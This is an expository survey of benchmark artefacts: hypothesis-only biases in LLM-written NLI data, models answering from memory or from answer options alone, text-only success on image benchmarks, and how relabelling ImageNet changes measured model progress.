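Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, repeated the collection of SNLI with language models in place of the workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 the original instructions, almost unchanged, and had each model write three hypotheses per photo caption. They used a third of SNLI's training premises, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model, and compared the results with a matching portion of SNLI.

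For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the SNLI worker wrote the contradiction "There are two women in the living room", and GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool". The models' hypotheses shared few words with SNLI's, and a manual reading of thousands showed that they were not paraphrases either, so the models were probably not reproducing SNLI from memory.

Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand. They agreed with the label for 94.3 percent of GPT-4's pairs, 89.7 percent of Llama's and 83.7 percent of Mistral's, compared with 92.7 percent for SNLI. They dropped PaLM 2, for which agreement was 77.0 percent. They then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. A fine-tuned BERT scored 72 percent on SNLI, 86 on Mistral's data, 91 on Llama's and 96 on GPT-4's. If we again assume that a classifier identifies some labels with certainty and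 guesses the rest, it would have to identify 58 percent of the labels to score 72 percent, and 94 percent to score 96.

GPT-4's data therefore had both the most accurate labels and the strongest artefacts. On all three machine-written datasets, BERT saw only the hypothesis but matched the recorded labels at least as often as the researchers, who had read both sentences. The differences are too small to be reliable with 300 pairs. BERT can do this because the recorded label is the one the prompt requested, and a hypothesis can carry traces of that request even when it doesn't fit the label, as was the case for about 30 percent of Mistral's entailments.

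The models repeated themselves far more than people did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, and Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. In the human-written SNLI portion, the most frequent give-away word for contradiction, "sleeping", occurs only 1,747 times. A Naive Bayes model using only ten words scored over 60 percent on each machine-written dataset, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

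Otherwise the models wrote much as the workers had, with general words in entailments, invented intentions or friendships in neutral hypotheses, and negation or incompatible activities in contradictions. Some clues, such as "someone", also appear in the prompt's worked example. "Someone" occurs 4,092 times in Llama's data, always in neutral hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied features of the prompt, which is plausible, but they did not test this by trying a different example.

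### Clues that work on another model's data

They also tested each classifier on the other datasets. The table gives the BERT classifiers' accuracy in percent, from an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024).

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
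|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on one model's hypotheses correctly labelled 68 to 81 percent of another model's, about twice the rate of guessing. The classifier trained on SNLI scored 16 points higher on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same shortcuts as SNLI's crowd workers, but more consistently.

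A second machine-written dataset may therefore be a poor check on a model trained on the first, as with SNLI and MultiNLI. The shared clues may come from habits that language models have in common or from the prompt. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because all the models received the same instructions and worked example.

Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, and the clues seem to be weaker in datasets whose makers took more care. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports a hypothesis-only T5-XXL model's scores on several datasets. The model scored 70.9 percent on SNLI but 51.6 percent on WANLI, a dataset of examples that a language model wrote and people revised. It scored 59.5 percent on INLI, which the paper introduces and which also has model-written hypotheses. Half of INLI's examples appear to be entailments, so always answering "entailment"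 would score about 50 percent.

### Answering from memory instead of the premise

Suppose the premise is "Google bought YouTube" and the hypothesis is "Google owns YouTube". A language model may answer "entailment" because the hypothesis follows from the premise, or because it remembers that Google owns YouTube. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that answering from memory has an effect similar to that of a hypothesis-only model, but the source is the pretraining text rather than a regularity in the inference dataset.

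In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B rely on the premise when they judge entailment, or on whether the hypothesis seems true by itself. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements about two named things. They first gave each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, keeping the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A model that relied on the premise would stop answering "entailment". The three models wrongly gave that answer 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, when they had judged the hypothesis true as when they had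 not. About a tenth of the new pairs were still entailments by accident, but that is too few to explain a doubling.

McKenna and colleagues also did the reverse, changing the names but not the logic. For example, "India exports tons of rice" became "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies". The label stays the same, because exporting tons of something still entails exporting it. With the original names, GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3 percent of the true entailments. This fell to 66.5 percent with rarely mentioned names and 55.3 percent with common ones, perhaps because text the model had memorised about well-known names interfered. LLaMA and PaLM lost 15 and 24 points with common names. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

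To measure the effect on scores, they compared pairs where memory gives the right label with pairs where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, while PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. These results are from a deliberately difficult part of Levy/Holt, in which the entailment holds in only one direction. On the first edition of RTE, PaLM's scores were much closer, at 87.1 and 83.4. Memory is probably also less useful on SNLI, whose captions describe people without naming them.

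With the names masked, the models relied on how common the verbs were. They wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise's verb was rarer than the hypothesis's. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this shortcut either. The shortcut is reasonable because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as "sprinting" entails "running". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found this pattern in four inference datasets, including MultiNLI, and found that fine-tuning on such data makes models rely on it more.

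Newer models keep to the text better, but not always when it leaves a question open. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026. Each model read a short text about a named person and recorded the person's occupation, age bracket and country, or answered that the text did not settle the matter. The texts named 995 public figures, and identical texts with made-up names served as a comparison.

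When the text contradicted the facts about the public figure, for instance by describing them as a plumber from Winnipeg, no model gave the remembered answer. When the text was silent, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percent of the time, the age bracket 14.9 percent and the country 6.8 percent. It never did so for the made-up names, and the other two models never did so at all. For example, when the text said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna recorded her occupation as entertainment. Of its unsupported answers, 98.6 percent were true, so a fact check would not have caught those.

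The contrast between contradiction and silence resembles an earlier one. RoBERTa mostly followed Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, while other models often ignored Elazar and colleagues' random ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour also depends on the instructions. It supplied the remembered occupation 29.3 percent of the time when the prompt promised a bonus for specific answers, and never when a sentence warned that the person might only share a famous person's name.

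### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many current tests of language models are multiple-choice, and the equivalent of a hypothesis-only model is one that sees the answer options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half the test questions and tested on the other half. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, is the share of answers a model would have to know to get the same score if it guessed the rest. All figures are percentages.

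| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone | Equivalent share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMLU consists largely of questions from human exams. MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be harder, adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, for a total of ten. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make shortcuts worse. A rough calculation supports this. If a classifier could spot the six added options and then did as well on the other four as it does on MMLU, it would score 39 percent, close to its actual 41 percent on MMLU-Pro. The calculation isn't proof, because the two benchmarks also differ in their questions.

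GoldenSwag is a corrected version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of a text. The corrections reduced the accuracy of models prompted with only the options, but the trained classifier scored even higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA's creators cut its options from four to two after others found that picking the odd one out worked well, and the classifier still scored 83 percent on the two-option version.

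### Inferring the missing question

Models without such training also beat chance. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. On ARC, which tests school science, GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent, against about 25 percent by chance.

They argue that this is often legitimate. In an example from *BenchMarker*, by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), the options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which requires the knowledge the question was meant to test, plus some skill at inference.

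To find out which was more common, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. In a few, the model relied on superficial cues, such as which number was "messiest", but in more of them it recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to infer the question. When a model proposed a question and chose the right option, its question matched the real one in meaning 83 percent of the time, against 9 percent when it chose wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77 and 13 percent.

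These figures fit the argument but do not establish it. The model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, although the explanations passed several consistency checks. The model may also have chosen its answer first and then invented a question to fit. If it picked the right option, even for a bad reason, that question is more likely to match the real one than if it had started from a wrong option. *From Small to Large* (2026) notes that difficulty may matter too, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to reconstruct. In that study, the strongest models could reconstruct only about a quarter of a set of medical questions from their four options.

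Inference also cannot easily explain the gain from training. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when prompted, and 41 percent after fine-tuning. Training on the options of other questions should teach the model few of the relevant facts, so much of the 18-point gain probably came from regularities in how the options were written. Some may have come from the model learning to attempt such an odd task.

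*BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if language models can answer it from the options alone and guess wrongly what the question was. A language model judges whether the guess is right, and it agreed with human raters on 82 percent of the examples they checked. By this standard, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found shortcuts in 21 percent of the questions in one of the 12 datasets they audited. The rule is lenient because a model may infer the question correctly and still choose its answer by a superficial cue.

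Answer options can raise scores without exaggerating the difference between models. *From Small to Large* compares a larger and a smaller model from each of six providers on four medical benchmarks. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, and the lead was wider without them in all six pairs. The options helped the smaller models more, so the multiple-choice scores understated the larger models' lead.

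### Image questions without the image

Researchers can apply the same test to questions about images by leaving out the image. In *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text scored 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. Sometimes the wording left only one plausible answer, and sometimes the models had already learned the fact needed to answer. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, presents a benchmark on which six open models scored between 1 and 9 percent without the image.

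Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separated what a model already knows from what it can learn from a benchmark's own patterns. They divided the test questions into five parts, trained a text-only Qwen2-7B on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They compared its score with the same model's score before training.

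On VSI-Bench, which has questions about the objects and layout in videos of rooms, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 percent. More than half of the counting questions, for example, have the answer "2". On MMMU, training barely changed the score (34.2 percent before and 33.6 after), yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. That knowledge is genuine, but the benchmark is supposed to measure visual understanding.

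Both routes can inflate gains. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 extra questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it. The advantage of seeing the video grew by only 1.6 points, so most of the improvement could have come from learning the usual answers. After they removed the 54 percent of questions with the most predictable answers, the gains on the rest were 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without. On MMMU, they compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision with language models of three sizes. Using a larger language model raised the score without images by more than adding the images did, so a gain on MMMU may reflect better knowledge more than better vision.

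*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, when they received no images. That ratio includes lucky guesses, which matter especially for one of the six, a radiology benchmark with only yes-or-no questions. In a separate experiment, closer to the original hypothesis-only test, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. It outscored leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

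They also made cleaned versions of three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the middle column calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark (questions before and after cleaning) | Model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (1,042 and 240) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
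| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 and 514) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730 and 428) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

Chance accuracy is 20 percent on the first two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro it is 25 percent if the questions have four options, as Asadi and colleagues say, or 10 percent if they have ten, as Chandak and colleagues say.

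Cleaning removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but many of the removed questions may be sound. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, 49 percent of the questions (1 − 0.8³) would get at least one right answer. As with SNLI's Hard examples, the clues in the remaining questions tend to point to wrong answers, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned MicroVQA.

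Asadi and colleagues take the changed rankings on two of the benchmarks as evidence that textual clues had inflated the original ones. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points before cleaning and trailed it by 1.1 afterwards. But GPT-5.1 had done slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images, so clues in the text may not have produced its lead, and a difference of 1.1 points on 428 questions could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so its lead probably doesn't come from better guessing, unless it scored low without images because it declined to answer more often.

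## Relabelling ImageNet: the gains on better labels

An ImageNet model may gain accuracy by learning to tell which search query returned a picture, without getting better at recognising objects. Several groups have looked for this effect by relabelling the validation images and comparing models' scores on the old and new labels.

### Three faults in the original labels

Many photographs show several objects but have one label. Beyer and colleagues describe an image labelled "pier" that also shows a dock, a speedboat, a sandbar and a seashore. All of these are ImageNet classes, but a model that answers "speedboat" is marked wrong. Estimates of how common this is vary with the method. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites one study that found more than one valid label for roughly 20 percent of images, and another that put the figure at 40 to 60 percent for a subset.

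Other labels are wrong because the workers who approved them were shown no alternative. A worker who doesn't know that "feather boa" is also a class may accept "quill" for something feathery. Similarly, a school bus was labelled "passenger car" and a necklace was labelled "chain". To measure how easily this happens, Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original task on 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, with about 14 possible labels per image, showing workers one label at a time. For nearly 40 percent of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original one. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture of a single object. When other workers saw the likely labels side by side, they chose far fewer.

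Some classes are also duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". These three faults would keep a model that recognises every object, but has learned nothing about how the labels were made, below 100 percent on the original labels. A model that scores higher than this one must have learned something about the labelling.

### How Beyer and colleagues collected new labels

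People can't quickly choose among 1,000 classes, so Beyer and colleagues first made a short list of candidate labels for each image. They combined the original label, the top prediction from each of 19 image models, and any other labels to which a model assigned unusually high confidence, which gave an average of 13 candidates per image. To shorten the list, they had five computer vision experts label 256 images, then searched for a small group of models whose candidates included almost all of the experts' labels. Six models covered 97 percent of those labels, with an average of 7.4 candidates per image.

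If the models all agreed with the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it. That left 24,889 images for crowd workers. In each task, a worker saw one image with up to eight candidate labels and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each label. Five workers did each task. Beyer and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates each worker's error rate. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, since telling species apart often takes an expert. They finished with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and discarded the 3,163 images left with no label.

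ReaL accuracy (short for "reassessed labels") is the share of the remaining images for which a model's best guess is among the accepted labels. If image i has the set of accepted labels Lᵢ,

ReaL accuracy(f) = (number of images for which f(xᵢ) is in Lᵢ) / 46,837.

The original labels score 90.0 percent on this measure. Two models had already scored higher in 2020, Noisy Student with 90.55 percent and BiT-L with 90.54 percent. When one of these models disagreed with the original label and only one of the two matched the new labels, it was more often the model's prediction.

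### Gains on the original and the new labels

Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. The table shows the same change across five models, using accuracies from Beyer and colleagues. The last two columns give the share of the earlier model's errors that the later model no longer makes.

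| From one model to the next | Gain, original labels | Gain, ReaL | ReaL gain per original point | Errors removed, original labels | Errors removed, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to VGG-16 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 1.06 | 35% | 43% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 0.87 | 23% | 28% |
| ResNet-152 to Assemble ResNet-152 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.65 | 27% | 25% |
| Assemble ResNet-152 to Noisy Student | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 27% | 17% |

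The original labels understated every model's accuracy, but by less as models improved. The gap was 7.5 points for VGG-16 and 2.2 for Noisy Student. The original labels therefore overstated the gains between good models. From VGG-16 to Noisy Student, accuracy rose 16.8 points on the original labels and 11.5 on the new ones. The ranking barely changed, though a few models with nearly equal scores, such as ResNet-50 and SimCLR, swapped places.

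Part of the decline could be a ceiling effect, but if the only limit were 100 percent accuracy, a better model could still remove about the same share of errors on both sets of labels. Assemble ResNet-152 roughly did this relative to ResNet-152, but Noisy Student then removed 27 percent of the remaining errors on the original labels and only 17 percent on ReaL.

The ceiling for ReaL may be lower than 100 percent, however, because the new labels contain mistakes too. When Beyer and colleagues asked raters to check answers that had been counted as mistakes, the raters judged many of those on the original labels to be correct, and a smaller but still noticeable number of those on ReaL. If the ceiling for ReaL were about 96 percent, the last step would have removed the same share of the avoidable errors on ReaL as of all errors on the original labels. But the original labels have more faults,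 so their ceiling would have to be lowered too, which would bring back some of the difference.

The choice of candidates has a smaller effect. BiT-L, but not Noisy Student, was one of the six models that supplied candidates, so an unusual but correct answer was more likely to be on the list if BiT-L gave it. That may be why the two have the same ReaL accuracy although Noisy Student is 0.8 points ahead on the original labels.

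Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Beyer and colleagues ran for another purpose. They trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers for either 90 or 900 passes through the training images. The longer training lowered accuracy on the original labels by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.9 points, and ReaL accuracy by 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points. All three networks therefore lost 0.8 or 0.9 points more on the ReaL labels. A ceiling on accuracy can't explain this, because accuracy was falling. The most likely explanation is that the networks kept learning the quirks of the training labels, which reduced the drop on the original validation labels because they have the same quirks.

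Two changes to the training largely prevented the damage. The first removed the roughly 10 percent of training images whose label didn't match BiT-L's predictions. The second treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that an image could be both "monitor" and "desk". With both changes, the 50-layer network trained for 900 passes scored 2.6 points higher on the original labels and 2.5 points higher on the new ReaL labels than it did with ordinary training.

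### The unbiased oracle

Beyer and colleagues also estimated how accurately a model could predict the original labels without relying on labelling habits. They imagined an "unbiased oracle" that recognises everything in an image and picks one of its valid labels at random. If an image has k valid labels, the oracle matches the original label with probability 1/k, so its expected accuracy on a class is the average of 1/k over that class's images.

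A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. All four labels are valid, so the oracle has a one in four chance of picking the ImageNet label. Over the whole class, the oracle scores 29.9 percent and the best models score 71.1 percent. The table gives the percentage scores for this class and four others.

| Class | Unbiased oracle | VGG-16 | Assemble ResNet-152 | Noisy Student |
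|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Convertible | 73.0 | 78.6 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Muzzle | 73.8 | 55.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Cucumber | 74.2 | 70.5 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| Swing | 87.5 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

The comparison covered 253 classes on which the oracle scored below 90 percent, excluding animals that are hard to tell apart. The strongest models outperformed the oracle across these classes. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet had come from exploiting biases in the labelling.

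The desktop computer class is poor evidence for the word "progress". VGG-16, a much older model, was already 30 points above the oracle on this class, and the newest models added 11 more. If models learned a habit here, they had learned most of it by the time of VGG-16. The 11-point gain is also smaller than the 17 points by which Noisy Student beats VGG-16 on ImageNet as a whole.

VGG-16 is below the oracle on muzzles, cucumbers and swings, and the newer models are above it. But a model can move from below the oracle to above it without changing how it selects a label. Suppose that VGG-16 detected 55 percent of muzzles and predicted "muzzle" whenever it detected one. A model that selected labels the same way but detected every muzzle would reach 100 percent.

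The oracle is also an odd standard because it chooses labels at random, which no sensible person would do. "Car wheel" is a valid label for about 40 percent of the pictures of convertibles, but few people would describe a photograph of a whole car that way. A model that names the most prominent object could easily beat the oracle without exploiting an artefact.

### When people and labels disagree about the main object

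Tsipras and colleagues could test this explanation because their workers had marked every distinct object in an image and chosen the main one. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those most workers chose a main object other than the one in the original label. Models still gave the original label for these 650 images much more often than a random choice among the objects would, which prominence, at least as people judge it, cannot explain.

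In the "pickelhaube" class, for example, people often consider the military uniform the main object, yet models name the spiked helmet. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models notice how often the two occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of the pickelhaube pictures include a uniform and that 5 percent of the uniform pictures include a pickelhaube. With equally large classes, the share of pictures showing both that have the label "pickelhaube" is

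0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 95 percent.

A model that recognised both objects and had learned these frequencies would be right 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the oracle.

Such a rule exploits the labelling and may fail on photographs from another source, but the model still has to find the helmet. A hypothesis-only model, by contrast, can succeed without the premise. A person asked to caption the picture might also mention the helmet because it is unusual. The 650 images are therefore good evidence that models learn which name ImageNet prefers, but they only weakly suggest that models recognise less than their scores imply.

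Duplicate classes are a purer test, since recognising the object doesn't help a model choose between them. Tsipras and colleagues found little sign that models had learned labelling habits from these classes. For the pairs that both people and models confused, none of their models did much better than chance at choosing the recorded label, and newer models had hardly improved. They give "rifle" and "assault rifle" as an example of classes this close in meaning. For other pairs, which people confused but models did not, the search engines had probably returned the right pictures for each name, so the models had learned a real difference that untrained workers could not see.

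Tsipras and colleagues also measured progress more directly, by asking workers whether they agreed with a model's answers. Workers agreed more often with models that were more accurate on the original labels, and the increase was larger than the additional matches with those labels could explain. By this measure, the models had improved. But workers accepted the best models' answers almost as often as they accepted the original labels, so Tsipras and colleagues warned that untrained workers could no longer tell whether any further gain was real.

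The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A slope of 0.51 still means progress, but at about half the apparent rate. Tsipras and colleagues' best model scored 84.6 percent on the original labels, and the steepest fall in Beyer and colleagues' data comes above that level. Both studies also found that the original labels make scores too low. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was more than 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when naming any of the objects counted as correct.

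ImageNet's organisers anticipated that an image might contain several objects, so they also reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the recorded label is among a model's five best guesses. This measure is too generous. When a recent model's best guess doesn't match the recorded label but top-5 accuracy counts the image as correct, the best guess names another object in the image only about 20 percent of the time.

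Other relabelling projects found that models still made real errors. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), trained people put multiple labels on 40,000 images from ImageNet and a newer test set. Only the latest models matched the best of the five human labellers, and on the 590 classes of objects people were still 4 percent more accurate than the best model on ImageNet. Two years later, *When does dough become a bagel?* reported that the best models reached 97 percent accuracy on a set with multiple labels. Nearly half of the predictions still marked wrong were actually correct, but 40 percent of them were obvious mistakes.

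Label errors could in principle also reverse a ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 6 percent of the validation labels are wrong. On corrected labels, ResNet-50 still beats the smaller ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 would overtake it if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percent. ResNet-50 must therefore do worse than ResNet-18 on those images, as one would expect if the larger network had learned more of the original mistakes.

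### ReImageNet

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) presents ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far. The team trained seven annotators of its own. Before labelling a class, an annotator studied its images and wrote a definition to fit them, because the official definition was often useless. The annotators then drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belonged to an ImageNet class. They worked through related classes together and could see suggestions from several models.

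The 2026 annotators found one valid label for 62.9 percent of the 50,000 images, several for 33.3 percent and none for 3.8 percent. The original label was wrong for about 12 percent of the images, made up of the 3.8 percent with no valid label and another 8.3 percent for which the annotators chose a different one. When ImageNet's organisers checked 1,500 test images in 2014, they found only five errors. The 2026 annotators knew the competing classes and had rewritten some of the definitions, which probably explains much of the difference.

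The share of images with several labels also depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. It is 14.9 percent in ReaL, 18.3 percent in Shankar and colleagues' labels and 21.6 percent in those of Tsipras and colleagues. Volkov and colleagues report a higher figure, which they attribute to having first asked annotators to label every visible object. They dropped that rule after annotators began zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the lower scores on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that repeats ImageNet's collection process, to images with several labels.

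The next table gives accuracy in percent on the 48,114 images with a valid class. The last two columns cover only the images with a single new label, split by whether that label matches the original. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. SigLIP 2 learned from images and captions on the web and picks the class name that best matches an image. The other three are supervised classifiers, trained on ImageNet's own labels.

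| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | One label, original right | One label, original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 | 80.92 | 46.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 | 78.88 | 45.71 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 | 94.23 | 42.60 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 | 93.79 | 36.74 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 | 96.00 | 36.30 |
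| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 | 96.91 | 35.58 |

Relabelling adds 5.10 points to GPT-5.4's score and almost nothing to EVA-02's, so EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. Its leads over two other supervised classifiers shrink too, from 4.3 points to 3.2 over EfficientNetV2 and from 1.5 to 0.9 over EfficientNet-L2, the Noisy Student network of 2020. Beyer and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for a newer model and an independent set of labels, although EVA-02 keeps most of its lead over both EfficientNets.

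On the single-label images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 is 10.5 points ahead of EVA-02. The way these images were chosen favours GPT-5.4, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that EVA-02 learned the mistakes in the original labels. The images are those on which annotators disagreed with the original labels, and EVA-02 agrees with those labels more than any other model. If some of the annotators' changes were wrong, EVA-02 would lose points for correct answers on those images.

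Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that this risk is real. They relabelled 625 of the classes and, a few months later, went back to images on which the annotators had rejected the original label. They showed the annotators several possible answers without saying where each came from. The annotators discarded their own new label about half the time on single-label images where GPT-4o had also disagreed with it.

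### Evidence of learned labelling habits

The figures for those 625 classes also show what models do when the annotators reject the original label. Kisel and colleagues list how often each model is right by the original labels, by the new ones, and by both at once, from which one can calculate how often it is right only by the original label. This can happen only on the 2,972 images for which the annotators replaced that label with another. The table gives the percentage of those images on which each model chose the rejected label, and the percentage on which it chose one that the annotators preferred. DINOv3 appears twice because it learned from unlabelled images and there are two ways to get a class from it.

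| Model | Source of its classes | Rejected original label | Annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Training on ImageNet labels | 61 | 28 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Training on ImageNet labels | 55 | 28 |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbours | Labels of the most similar training images | 54 | 28 |
| DINOv3, text | Best-matching class name | 44 | 36 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Best-matching class name | 48 | 34 |
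| GPT-4o | Choice from a list of class names | 38 | 38 |

EVA-02 chose the rejected label about twice as often as one of the annotators' labels, while GPT-4o chose both equally often. Annotator errors could explain some of this, since a more accurate model would match more of the original labels that were wrongly rejected. But on single-label images where the two sets of labels agree, EVA-02 scores 96 percent and GPT-4o 86. Even if the annotators had been wrong about all 2,972 images, a difference in accuracy of that size would account for only about 10 points of the 23-point gap in how often the two models chose the rejected label. Between EVA-02 and SigLIP 2, it would account for 4 points of a 13-point gap. This assumes that the difference in accuracy is no larger on the 2,972 images than on easier ones.

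The two versions of DINOv3 make a cleaner comparison, because the main difference between them is whether they use ImageNet's labels. The nearest-neighbour version behaves like the supervised classifiers, though ImageNet labels weren't used to train its network. It has a larger network than the text version, but its lead shrinks from 3.2 points on the original labels to 0.6 on the new ones. This suggests that most of its lead on the original labels came from access to ImageNet's labels.

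A batching mishap shows how much information about the labels can raise a model's score. Kisel and colleagues sent images to GPT-4o ten at a time. With the images in random order, it scored 75.8 percent on the original labels and 80.8 percent on the new ones. When all ten images came from the same original class, it scored 86.0 and 84.6 percent. GPT-4o tended to give the whole batch one label, which raised its score by about 10 points on the original labels and 4 on the new ones. Grouping the images by class gave it a hint about the original labels, and with that hint its results resembled a supervised classifier's.

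### Other reasons for the narrower gap

Learned habits are only part of the reason the language models catch up. Scoring on the new labels is also lenient, because naming any valid object counts as correct. On the 625 classes, EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o falls from 13.7 points to 7.7. By the same arithmetic as before, roughly half of that fall comes from images whose label the annotators replaced. The rest comes from images with several valid labels, including the original one, and from images with no valid class, for which Kisel and colleagues accept every answer.

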